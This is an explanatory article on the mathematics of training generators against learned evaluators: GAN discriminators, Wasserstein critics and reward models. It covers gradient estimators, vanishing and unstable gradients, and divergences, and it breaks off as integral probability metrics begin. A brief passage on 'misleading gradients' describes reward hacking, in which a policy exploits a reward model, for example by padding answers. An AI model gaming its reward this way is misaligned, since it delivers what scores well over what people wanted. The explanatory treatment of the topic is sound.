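# Vanishing and unstable gradients from adversarially trained discriminators, critics and reward models

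## How does a learned evaluator's judgement become a gradient?

A learned evaluator is a model that judges another model's outputs and provides the signal used to train that model. Developers use one when they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for it, for example when they want pictures that look like photographs or summaries that readers prefer. The model being trained is called the generator. It is also called the policy when it is trained with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that received a high reward.

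Both models are usually neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time and needs a gradient, which is the rate at which some quantity changes as each parameter increases. An evaluator could rank every output correctly and still be useless for training if its rankings gave no usable gradient.

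### Discriminators, critics and reward models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design in which the two models train against each other, the generative adversarial network or GAN. A generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z), such as an image. A discriminator D takes an output x and returns a probability, between 0 and 1, that x came from the training data and not from G. One value function (no relation to the value functions of reinforcement learning, which predict future reward) governs both:

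V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average over real examples in the first term and over noise in the second. Updates to D increase V, and updates to G decrease it. If D outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one, V is about −0.21. If D outputs 0.5 for every image, V is −log 4, or about −1.39. D is trained as an ordinary supervised classifier with two labels and loss −V. G affects only the second term.

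Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between k discriminator updates and one generator update, using k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would have required too much computation and, on a finite dataset, caused overfitting. Each network's loss depends on the other network's parameters, which its own updates can't change, so the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks treats training as a game rather than a single optimisation problem.

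A critic in Wasserstein training, a later variant of the GAN, uses the same two sets of data but returns an unbounded score f(x) instead of a probability. Its training maximises the average score of real examples minus the average score of generated ones, under a limit on how steeply f may change. Without that limit, the critic could increase the difference indefinitely by multiplying its scores. More recently, "critic" has also come to mean a language model that writes criticism of another model's answer. Developers train this kind of critic to predict critiques that people have written, or use reinforcement learning to reward critiques that prove valid. Because its output is text, developers have to turn it into a grade or a revised answer before they can use it for training.

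Reward models learn from comparisons. A person reads a prompt x with two answers and marks one of them, a, as better than the other, b. The model gives each answer a score r, and the usual loss takes its form from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a scores one point higher than the other answer, the predicted chance that the person prefers a is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding fifty points to every answer to a given prompt would not change it, and a single score has no meaning on its own. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for the kinds of answer that people compared. Developers usually then freeze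 the reward model and train the policy to raise its score, whereas a discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest outputs.

Much of the theory of these evaluators runs through two measures of the difference between probability distributions, which Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, define in the standard way. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

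KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero only when P and Q agree, and it is not symmetric. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. If P gives any probability to an outcome that Q rules out, KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both features by comparing each distribution with their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

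JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The JS divergence between the two coins is 0.10. It is at most log 2, about 0.69, and reaches that value whenever P and Q have no outcome in common, no matter how far apart they are. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a generator trained against the best possible discriminator in effect minimises the JS divergence between its outputs and the data, so this upper limit will matter later.

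### Two things people mean by "adversarially trained"

In a GAN, the discriminator's adversary is the generator. The two models improve in turn, each against the current version of the other, which is called co-training. After training, people usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

Robustness researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean taking a model that already judges inputs, finding inputs that it misjudges, and training it on those inputs with the correct labels. They may find the inputs by following the evaluator's own gradient, or by using human testers or another model. Formally, the training minimises the worst loss that any permitted alteration of an input can produce. The purpose is to harden the evaluator itself, so a reward model hardened this way may never have had a generator training beside it. A GAN's discriminator, which does train beside a generator,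 may still be easy to fool with inputs that the generator never produced.

Hardening and co-training can overlap. Suppose developers train a policy against a reward model, collect the bad answers that scored well, have people mark them down, retrain the reward model and start the policy again. This is hardening, in which the policy searches for the bad answers, and over enough rounds it is also a slow form of co-training. The distinction matters because a result on the stability of co-training may not apply to an evaluator that stays fixed while the policy learns.

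### Two routes from a score to the generator

Let s(x) be the evaluator's score for a sample x, and let θ be the generator's parameters. Training the generator requires the gradient of the average score, E[s(x)], with respect to θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the ways to estimate this gradient from samples. Nearly all training in this field uses one of two of these methods.

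The pathwise gradient needs an output that is a smooth function of the parameters and some noise: x = g(z, θ). The noise does not depend on θ, so one can move the derivative inside the average and apply the chain rule:

∇E[s(x)] = E[ (∂s/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ) ]

The factor ∂s/∂x is the evaluator's slope, the change in its score per small change in each part of the output. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the slope consists of 12,288 numbers, each indicating whether raising or lowering one colour value would increase the score. Multiplying by ∂x/∂θ converts these into a gradient for the generator's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a GAN's generator learns about the data only through the discriminator's slope, since no training image enters its update directly.

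The policy gradient leaves the evaluator closed and differentiates the probability of the output instead. Write p(x) for the probability that the generator produces x. The gradient of Σ p(x) s(x) is Σ s(x) ∇p(x), because s does not depend on θ. The rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x), which turns the sum back into an average that samples can estimate:

∇E[s(x)] = E[ s(x) · ∇log p(x) ]

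In practice, one samples outputs, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE. It works with any evaluator that returns a number, including a person or a program that runs tests.

Text needs the policy gradient because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list. A small change in θ shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so ∂x/∂θ has no useful meaning. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that for common discrete distributions, no pathwise formula is exact for every differentiable evaluator. There are approximations, but they bias the gradient. Straight-through estimators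 keep the sampled token and use a made-up derivative in the backward pass, while Gumbel-Softmax replaces the token with a smooth blend of candidates. Gumbel-Softmax also has a temperature setting that can reduce the bias at the risk of more variance. The policy gradient avoids this bias, but a whole answer gets a single reward. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the basic method multiplies every term in that sum by the same reward, however well or badly each token was chosen.

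A step function shows how differently the two routes use an evaluator. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses one to make the point about robot simulators. Suppose the generator draws a single number x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator gives a score of 1 if x is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When θ is −1, about 15.9% of draws score 1. The derivative of this pass rate with respect to θ is 0.242, which is the gradient an estimator should find.

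With the pathwise estimator, every sample lands on a flat part of the step function, where the slope is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero no matter how many samples are drawn. Its variance, the usual measure of reliability, is also zero, which makes the estimate look perfectly reliable.

In the policy-gradient method, ∇log p(x) for this bell curve is x − θ, the distance of the draw from the centre. Failing draws contribute nothing. Passing draws make up 0.159 of the total and contribute an average distance of 1.525, so the average over all draws is 0.159 × 1.525 = 0.242. This is the correct gradient, and the estimator gets it without using the evaluator's slope, because the passing draws scored higher than the others and lay to the right.

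If the centre moves to −3, only about one draw in 740 passes, and 87% of batches of 100 draws contain no pass. Every score in such a batch is the same, so the policy gradient provides no learning signal either. If the evaluator were instead a gentle ramp, s(x) = x/1000, the pathwise estimate from a single draw would equal the exact gradient, 0.001. Single-draw policy-gradient estimates would average 0.001, but with a standard deviation more than three times as large.

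So the pathwise gradient requires a slope where the outputs lie, and the policy gradient requires differences in score among the outputs the policy samples. Mohamed and colleagues state the second condition exactly: the policy gradient equals the covariance between the score and ∇log p(x), and its square can be no larger than the product of their variances. A constant score therefore gives zero gradient, and subtracting a fixed baseline from all the scores leaves the average gradient unchanged. This is useful because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. The baseline does affect the noise, however. Adding 100 to every score in the step example (with the centre back at −1) leaves the average estimate at 0.242, but single estimates then scatter by about 100 instead of 0.6. Language-model developers often use the average score of several answers to the same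 prompt as the baseline and divide by the spread of those scores, which gives group-normalised rewards.

### Four faults in the gradient

A gradient vanishes when it is close to zero even though the outputs could still improve a lot. The flat step causes this on the pathwise route, and the batch of identical scores causes it on the policy-gradient route. Goodfellow and colleagues described the problem in the first GAN paper. Early in training, the discriminator can reject generated samples with high confidence, and the term log(1 − D(G(z))) then saturates, meaning that it hardly changes with its input.

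An exploding gradient is one so large that a single update ruins the generator. An evaluator with score 1000x would produce a gradient of exactly 1000 on every draw. Depth can also make a gradient explode, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per layer, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million.

When the problem is high variance, the gradient is right on average, but the estimates scatter so widely that a realistic number of them is a poor guide. This can be hard to detect when the function is a smooth but very steep step. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) considers a sigmoid, σ(x/T), which turns into a step as T shrinks. At T = 0.01 it is still smooth, and with draws centred at −1 the pathwise gradient is correct on average, close to 0.242. But nearly all of that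 average comes from the 2.4% of draws that land within 0.05 of zero, where the slope climbs as high as 25. Roughly 78% of batches of ten draws contain none of them, and such a batch gives a gradient near zero with hardly any scatter. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, meaning that the estimator is correct on average and looks precise but is badly wrong in most samples.

Both the policy gradient and the pathwise gradient can have high variance. The variance of the policy gradient tends to grow with the number of dimensions in the output. For the pathwise gradient, Mohamed and colleagues report a variance bound that does not depend on dimension but grows with the square of the evaluator's steepest slope. They also note that when the scoring function is itself learning, its shape changes during training, so the estimator with lower variance at the start may have higher variance later.

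The remaining fault is a misleading gradient. It has a sensible size and little noise, and it is the correct gradient of the evaluator's score, but it leads towards outputs that people do not want. The result is usually called reward hacking. For example, if most of the comparisons used to train a reward model happened to favour the longer answer, the gradient may steadily push the policy towards padding.

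The step example shows why this is so hard to notice. Suppose people want x to lie between 0 and 1, but the evaluator has learned only that x should be at least 0. With the centre at −1, the evaluator's gradient is 0.242 to the right, and moving right brings more outputs into the wanted range. With the centre at +1, the evaluator gives the same gradient. Even the scatter of the policy-gradient estimates is the same in both places if the average score is subtracted as a baseline. But moving right from +1 reduces the share of outputs in the wanted range, at a rate of about 0.16 per unit.

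Researchers can detect vanishing, exploding and noisy gradients by taking measurements during training, at least with enough samples, and can treat them with methods such as smoother evaluators, baselines, clipping and larger batches. No statistic of the gradient shows whether it is misleading, so someone has to check the outputs against a judgement from outside the evaluator. If the gradient is misleading, a larger batch only gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong direction.

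## Why does the gradient vanish or become erratic as the discriminator improves?

In practice, the generator's updates tend to get worse as the discriminator gets better, even though the theory of the original GAN suggests that the generator should learn fastest from the most accurate discriminator available.

### The best possible discriminator

Write P(x) for the probability of an output x in the data and Q(x) for its probability under the generator. The GAN value function is then a sum over all possible outputs:

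V = Σ [ P(x) log D(x) + Q(x) log(1 − D(x)) ]

Suppose the discriminator can take any value at one x without affecting its values elsewhere. One can then maximise each term of the sum separately. The derivative of a term with respect to D(x) is P(x)/D(x) − Q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and it is zero when

D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is the optimal discriminator, D*. If the fair coin from earlier is the data and the coin that lands heads nine times in ten is the generator, D* is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, for heads and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for tails. It is higher for tails because a toss that lands tails probably came from the fair coin.

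Putting D* back into V gives the average of log(P/(P + Q)) over the data plus the average of log(Q/(P + Q)) over the generator's outputs. P + Q is twice the even mixture of the two distributions, so each average is a KL divergence to the mixture minus log 2. Therefore

V(D*) = 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4

For the two coins this is −1.18. The lowest possible value is −log 4, or −1.39, which the generator reaches only when Q equals P and D* is 0.5 everywhere.

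For this loss, the generator's gradient with D held fixed at D* equals the gradient of 2 JS, even though D* depends on Q. This is because D* maximizes V, so a small change in D has no first-order effect on V. In the coin example, both gradients are 1.35 per unit of heads probability. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, prove the same for all f-divergences, the measures built from the ratio of two probabilities, which include KL and JS. They conclude that the best-trained discriminator gives the best estimate of the generator's gradient, and that if a strong discriminator gives a weak gradient, the divergence itself must have a weak gradient.

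### When a perfect discriminator exists

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) starts from the observation that when a discriminator is trained to convergence against a fixed generator, its error goes to zero, even if the generator produces good images. By the formula V(D*) = 2 JS − log 4, the best discriminator should still make errors whenever the JS divergence is below its maximum of log 2. The divergence must therefore be at its maximum, even for these good generators.

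Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometric. A generator that turns 100 noise values into an image of 12,288 colour values cannot reach most of the space of images. They prove that for standard networks the outputs lie on a collection of manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents) with no more dimensions than the noise has. There is also evidence that real data concentrate near low-dimensional manifolds; for example, an image with randomly chosen pixels almost never looks like a photograph.

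Their first theorem covers the case where the data and the generator's outputs lie in separate closed and bounded regions, so that some distance δ separates them. A smooth discriminator can then equal 1 within δ/3 of the data and 0 within δ/3 of the outputs, changing only in between. It classifies every example correctly, but its gradient is zero at every example because it is constant nearby.

The second theorem allows the two manifolds to cross, as two curves on a sheet of paper may. If each distribution is spread continuously over its manifold, the crossing points have zero probability, so a perfect discriminator with zero slope at almost every example still exists. The theorem does not cover manifolds that coincide along a stretch or touch without crossing, but Arjovsky and Bottou prove that an arbitrarily small random shift removes such an alignment with probability 1. For images, even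 a crossing is unlikely, because two 100-dimensional surfaces placed at random in a space of 12,288 dimensions almost surely miss each other.

Under these conditions the JS divergence is exactly log 2 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close the manifolds are. For example, if the data lie on one line and the generator's outputs lie on a parallel line, the JS divergence stays at log 2 and drops to zero only when the lines coincide. Its gradient is zero while the lines are apart, so gradient descent on it would not move the generator's outputs closer to the data.

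No real discriminator is exactly optimal, so the third step concerns approximations. Let ε bound how far D is from the perfect, flat D* anywhere, counting the error in its value plus the error in its slope. Let M bound the typical size (the root mean square) of the change in the generator's output per unit change in its parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 − D(G(z))) is, up to sign, the slope of D times the generator's own derivative, divided by 1 − D. On generated outputs D* is 0 and flat, so the slope of D is at most ε and 1 − D is at least 1 − ε. Hence

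size of the generator's gradient < M · ε/(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.11 M, and at ε = 0.001 it is about 0.001 M. Developers who use this loss therefore seem to have to choose between a lightly trained discriminator, whose gradient is a poor guide to the JS divergence, and a well-trained one, which provides hardly any gradient.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, then a widely used convolutional GAN for images. They trained one for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze the generator at each stage, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. It did so even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples were very good. The norm of the generator's gradient under the original loss fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator iterations.

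The experiment confirms that the gradient vanishes when a discriminator trains for thousands of steps against a fixed generator. In ordinary co-training, the generator changes after every step or every few steps, so the discriminator may never get that far ahead.

### Changing the generator's loss

"Generative Adversarial Nets", the first GAN paper, proposed avoiding saturation by having the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Both losses decrease as the discriminator rates the generator's outputs as more likely to be real, but their slopes differ.

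The discriminator's last layer converts an unbounded number, the logit a, into a probability, D = σ(a). With respect to a, the slope of the original loss, log(1 − D), has size D, and the slope of the alternative, −log D, has size 1 − D. For a generated image with a logit of −10, D is about 0.00005, so the size of the slope is about 0.00005 for the original loss and about 1 for the alternative. At a logit of 0, both are 0.5. At +10, −log D has almost no slope, but by then the image already passes as real. Researchers therefore call −log D the non-saturating loss and log(1 − D) the saturating or minimax loss.

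A slope of 1 with respect to the logit is still multiplied by the logit's slope with respect to the image. Suppose all the data sit at 0, all the generated outputs sit at 1, and the discriminator's logit is the line a(x) = w(½ − x). The two points are separable, so raising w always lowers the discriminator's loss, and continued training makes the line steeper.

| Steepness w | D at the generated point | Gradient from log(1 − D) | Gradient from −log D |
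|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.0000000021 | 0.000000082 | 40 |

The generated point stays at the same distance from the data in every row, and only the discriminator's training changes. The −log D gradient keeps growing while the other loss's gradient vanishes, so the size of the −log D gradient depends on how long the discriminator has trained as well as on how wrong the generator is. A learning rate that suits the first row would make the generator overshoot in the last row.

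Arjovsky and Bottou measured the same pattern in their frozen DCGANs. With the −log D loss, the gradient norms grew quickly as the new discriminator trained, and the curves became noisier, except in the generator that had already converged. In all cases, updates with these gradients noticeably lowered sample quality.

They also proved that the gradient of −log D follows a Cauchy distribution under certain assumptions about the noise. The theorem assumes that the discriminator's value and slope differ from those of the perfect discriminator by independent Gaussian errors, and that the errors at different points are independent too. On generated outputs the perfect discriminator and its slope are both zero, so only the errors remain. Computing the gradient of −log D involves dividing the slope by the value, which here means dividing one Gaussian variable by another, and this produces the Cauchy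 distribution.

A Cauchy variable has no finite variance, and about one draw in 157 is more than a hundred times the median size. The mean of a thousand independent draws is spread as widely as a single draw, so a larger batch, the usual treatment for a noisy gradient, would not reduce the noise. Clipping the extreme values would leave an average update of zero, because the distribution is centred on zero.

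The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, and Arjovsky and Bottou call the assumption that the two errors are independent too strong. It can't hold in a discriminator with a sigmoid output. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so dividing it by D cancels the tiny denominator and leaves (1 − D) times the slope of the logit. Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time, where −log D is undefined. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the update of an ordinary GAN. The measured growth in gradient norms is better evidence of instability, and a logit that becomes steeper and more irregular during training is enough to explain it.

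### Which divergence does −log D follow?

The minimax loss follows the JS divergence when the discriminator is optimal. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what −log D follows instead. Let θ₀ be the generator's current parameters, Q₀ its current distribution and D* the optimal discriminator for Q₀, held fixed while θ moves. The loss splits into two parts:

−log D* = −log(D*/(1 − D*)) − log(1 − D*)

In the first part, D*/(1 − D*) equals P/Q₀. Its average over the generator's outputs is the average of log(Q₀/P), which is KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q₀). The last term is zero at θ₀ and cannot go below zero, so it is at a minimum there and its gradient is zero. This part therefore contributes the gradient of KL(Q‖P). The second part is the minimax loss with its sign reversed, and contributes minus the gradient of 2 JS. In total, the update follows the gradient of

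KL(Q‖P) − 2 JS(P, Q)

The coin example confirms this. With respect to the generator's heads probability, the gradient of the KL term is log 9, or 2.197, and that of 2 JS is 1.350, a difference of 0.847. The update computed directly from the discriminator's two outputs, −log 0.357 + log 0.833, is also 0.847.

Arjovsky and Bottou thought that the minus sign looked like a fault in the update, because it seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues showed that the worry is unfounded. Writing out the logarithms gives

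KL(Q‖P) − 2 JS(P, Q) = 2 KL((P + Q)/2 ‖ P)

The right-hand side is a divergence, since it is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. It equals, up to a constant factor, what Shannon and colleagues call the softened reverse KL. Unlike the JS divergence, it has no upper limit, so it can have a strong gradient when the generator is still far from the data.

This cost also penalizes the generator's mistakes very unequally. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters and the generator reproduces one of them perfectly but never produces the other. The cost is only 0.26. If the generator instead covers both clusters but half of its outputs fall where there are no data, the cost is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou pointed to the same imbalance in KL(Q‖P) to explain why GANs tend to produce convincing samples while omitting parts of the data. The imbalance is probably only part of the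 explanation. Shannon and colleagues examined the logits of a discriminator for StyleGAN, a face generator trained with −log D and a penalty on the discriminator's slope. The discriminator could usually tell real from generated images, but the distribution of its logits showed no substantial sign of missing clusters.

One can easily get the wrong divergence by looking at the loss in a different way. With the optimal discriminator in place, the value of the −log D loss is

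log 2 + KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖(P + Q)/2)

If the generator descended this expression, its gradient for the coins would be 1.32, but the gradient used in training is 0.85. They differ because differentiating the value lets the discriminator re-optimise as the generator moves, while in training the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step. For the minimax loss the two calculations agree, since the discriminator is at the maximum of the same function that the generator minimises. Under −log D the two models have different losses, so the calculations disagree. To find which divergence a generator follows, we therefore have to differentiate with the discriminator fixed and look for the divergence with that gradient. In 2016, Poole and colleagues matched the value instead and, as Shannon and colleagues show, arrived at a similar divergence, but not the one that training minimises.

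The choice of generator loss affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. If the generator can match the data exactly, every divergence has its minimum at the same place. Shannon and colleagues tested a case where it can't. The data were a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, and the generator could produce only a single bell curve with an adjustable centre and width. They trained the generator for 4,000 updates, with five discriminator updates for each. The minimax loss settled near the minimum of the JS divergence and −log D near the minimum of the softened reverse KL, which are different bell curves. Each loss gave nearly the same result when they replaced the learned discriminator with the exact optimal one. So −log D can lead to a different solution, although the first GAN paper presented it as a way to speed up descent on the JS divergence.

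### Does training find the flat discriminator?

Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a flat, perfect discriminator exists, but not that gradient training of a neural network reaches one. The bound M · ε/(1 − ε) doesn't prove this either, because it applies only if D is already close to the flat discriminator in both value and slope.

Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, point out that a discriminator trains on a finite number of examples. If the data and the generator's outputs vary continuously, no real example exactly equals a generated one. The best discriminator for those examples is then 1 on every real one, 0 on every generated one and can take any value elsewhere, so a flat perfect discriminator exists even when the two distributions overlap completely. Sinn and Rawat consider this the main reason gradients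 vanish, and their explanation doesn't require low-dimensional manifolds. They also note that such a discriminator would reward a generator for reproducing the training examples and would guarantee nothing else. They suggest that limited network capacity and incomplete training can prevent this in practice, although the right amount of either is hard to find.

That result allows the discriminator to be any function, which weakens the case for vanishing gradients as much as it supports it. The discriminator's loss depends only on its values at the examples, so a function that is flat around each generated image can have exactly the same loss as one that slopes steeply towards the data. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) show formally in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* that if the discriminator can be any function, its loss does not determine its slope at the generated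 points. The loss therefore supports no conclusion about the generator's gradient.

This also explains how the generator can receive a gradient from a loss that never changes. The JS divergence between two finite sets of examples that share no points is log 2, and it stays there when the generated points move slightly, so its gradient is zero. But the generator's update uses the slope of a fixed discriminator. The calculation that equated this slope with the gradient of the divergence assumed that the optimum determines D where the outputs are about to move. With finite samples, the optimum doesn't determine D there, so the discriminator's behavior depends on its architecture and training.

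Franceschi and colleagues analysed discriminators with infinitely wide layers, an idealisation that makes the mathematics of training tractable. They proved that gradient ascent from a given starting point leads to a unique discriminator, defined over the whole space, and that for standard architectures it has a well-defined gradient everywhere or almost everywhere. In their tests the gradient was not zero for a GAN with squared-error losses, even though the theoretical loss for an optimal discriminator is constant. They moved a set of points towards eight target clusters by following the discriminator's gradient directly, without a generator network. The points matched the targets perfectly when the discriminator's loss was the difference between average scores. For that loss they also showed that the discriminator's learned component grows in proportion to training time, which gives a reason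 for the common practice of training it for only a few steps.

The infinite-width limit is a strong simplification, because it fixes in advance how the network generalises from one point to another. On small problems, networks of ordinary width behaved much like the infinite ones, but this doesn't prove that discriminators of the size and kind used for photographs would do the same.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) gave the main empirical reply in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*. They objected that criticism of "standard" GANs often concerned the minimax loss, whereas most implementations, including the code for the first GAN paper, used −log D. They also tested the parallel-lines problem experimentally. The data lay along one line and the generator started on a parallel line, so the JS divergence was at its maximum and gave the generator no direction to move. A GAN trained with −log D still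 moved its outputs onto the data.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the test with lines placed at random in higher-dimensional spaces. The discriminator had one hidden layer and received five updates per generator update. For each setting, they trained the generator for 200,000 steps and compared the learned distribution with the true one, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. The GANs learned the line, both when the generator could produce only a line and when it had more dimensions than it needed. But at a fixed learning rate, the GAN trained with −log D could fit less well as the dimension of the space grew. Without further measures, it was also the most sensitive to its settings of all the variants they tried.

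Their other example was two widely separated bell curves. Suppose both have standard deviation 1, with the data centred on 0 and the generator on 10. The optimal discriminator's logit is 50 − 10x, which is −50 at the generator's centre, so D and its slope are both practically zero there. The average gradient of the minimax loss is about 0.0000045. The gradient of −log D is almost exactly 10, even though the discriminator is optimal, because taking the logarithm recovers the logit's slope even where D is almost flat.

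Fedus and colleagues concluded that GAN training need not decrease a divergence at every step and is better seen as a game moving towards an equilibrium. Shannon and colleagues disagreed about what the bell curves show. The softened reverse KL predicts exactly the gradient of 10, so the example is evidence only against descent on the JS divergence. The fixed-discriminator calculation supports them on this point.

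The parallel lines are harder to explain with Shannon and colleagues' account. The generated line lies outside the support of the data, so the softened reverse KL is infinite there and has no gradient. Shannon and colleagues assume that both distributions give some probability density to every point, and they acknowledge that real generators often violate this. Success on the lines seems to depend on the discriminator having a slope between the examples, which Franceschi and colleagues attribute to its architecture and limited training. The two demonstrations therefore have different explanations, and we can learn much about an optimal discriminator only from the bell curves.

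Fedus and colleagues compared GANs on coloured handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and photographs of faces, and tried 27 combinations of learning rates and noise sizes for each model. With −log D alone, some runs collapsed severely and produced very little variety. Penalising the slope of the discriminator made training more stable and the results less dependent on the settings. The −log D models with this penalty performed about as well as a Wasserstein GAN, using one discriminator update per generator update where the Wasserstein GAN needed five. The penalty came from work on the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far apart two distributions are, but it also helped these models, which don't use that distance.

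In the line experiments, Fedus and colleagues also varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Training with the −log D loss worked with 1, 5 or 10 updates, but with 100 the generator fitted the data badly. This agrees with the deterioration that Arjovsky and Bottou measured with frozen generators. It also limits the reply to them, because the successes came from discriminators that had not trained for long against any one version of the generator. The GAN with a slope penalty tolerated the extra updates better, though more updates did not always bring it closer to the data.

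## Does a different divergence give a better gradient?

The JS divergence reaches its maximum as soon as the data and the generator's outputs stop overlapping. One remedy is to train against a measure that still changes when the two distributions are far apart. Most candidates are either f-divergences or integral probability metrics. An f-divergence, such as KL or JS, compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same output. An integral probability metric compares the average scores that a function gives to samples from each distribution, using the function from a restricted class that separates the two averages most.

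### f-divergences

With P for the data and Q for the generator, an f-divergence has the form

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

where f is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(P‖Q).

For images nobody knows P(x) or Q(x), so nobody can compute this sum directly. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used a variational formula to turn it into a training objective for an evaluator T:

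D_f(P‖Q) = max over T of ( E_P[T(x)] − E_Q[f*(T(x))] )

Here f*(t), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value that ut − f(u) takes for any u. Both averages can be estimated from samples alone. The maximum occurs at T = f′(P/Q), the derivative of f at the ratio of probabilities, and a network that can't represent this function gives a lower bound on the divergence. For KL, f*(t) is e^(t−1) and the best T is 1 + log(P/Q). With the fair coin from earlier as P and the biased one as Q, T is 0.41 for heads and 2.61 for tails. T averages 1.51 under P and f*(T) averages 1 under Q. The difference, 0.51, is the KL divergence found earlier. The original GAN is the case T = log D.

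The same formula gives the generator's gradient. The generator lowers the average of −f*(T(x)) with T fixed. Differentiating this at the best T shows that each output x moves up the slope of log r, scaled by r²f″(r), where r = P(x)/Q(x). Because log r, the logit of the optimal discriminator, doesn't depend on f, every f-divergence moves an output in the same direction, and the choice of f only sets the multiplier.

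| Divergence | f(u) | Best T | Value without overlap | Multiplier on the slope of log r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | u log u | 1 + log r | infinite | r |
| Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P) | −log u | −1/r | infinite | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ log(2r/(1 + r)) | log 2 | r/(2(1 + r)) |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(r − 1) | infinite | 2r² |

When the generator produces something that almost never occurs in the data, r is close to zero. The multiplier then vanishes for KL, JS and Pearson, and only the reverse KL keeps the full slope. In the previous section's example of two bell curves, with the data centred on 0 and the generator on 10, the slope of log r has size 10 everywhere, so the reverse KL gives a gradient of size 10 on every draw. The exact gradient of KL(P‖Q) also has size 10, but a draw at the generator's centre contributes only about 2 × 10⁻²¹.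 Nearly all of the average comes from draws about ten standard deviations from that centre, which no realistic batch contains. The resulting error is a more extreme form of the steep sigmoid's empirical bias.

Nowozin and colleagues also generalised the −log D trick by having the generator raise T itself instead of lowering −f*(T), which they found useful for other divergences too. This change divides every multiplier in the table by r. With a KL evaluator the multiplier becomes 1, so a generator that raises the output of an evaluator trained for KL(P‖Q) follows the gradient of the reverse KL. With a reverse-KL evaluator the multiplier becomes 1/r, which explodes on poor outputs.

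Developers often connect the Pearson divergence with the least-squares GAN, whose discriminator is trained with squared error to output 1 on data and 0 on generated samples. The best such discriminator is again P/(P + Q), and its loss is ½ − ¼ Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q). The sum is twice the Pearson divergence from P to the even mixture of P and Q, and equals the Vincze-Le Cam divergence up to a constant factor. Unlike the plain Pearson divergence, it stays finite, but like JS, it is constant whenever the distributions do not overlap.

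Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves under five divergences, and each fitted curve scored best on the divergence used to train it. The learned centre was 1.03 under KL and 1.56 under the reverse KL. However, when they trained GANs on photographs of classrooms with the original GAN objective, KL and squared Hellinger (another f-divergence), they judged the samples from all three equally realistic. Like Shannon and colleagues, they expect a difference only when the generator can't match the data. The classroom comparison is weak evidence that the three objectives work equally well, because it relied on looking at a few samples from each.

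### Integral probability metrics

An integral probability metric drops f* and restricts T instead:

D(P, Q) = max over T in a class 𝒯 of | E_P[T(x)] − E_Q[T(x)] |

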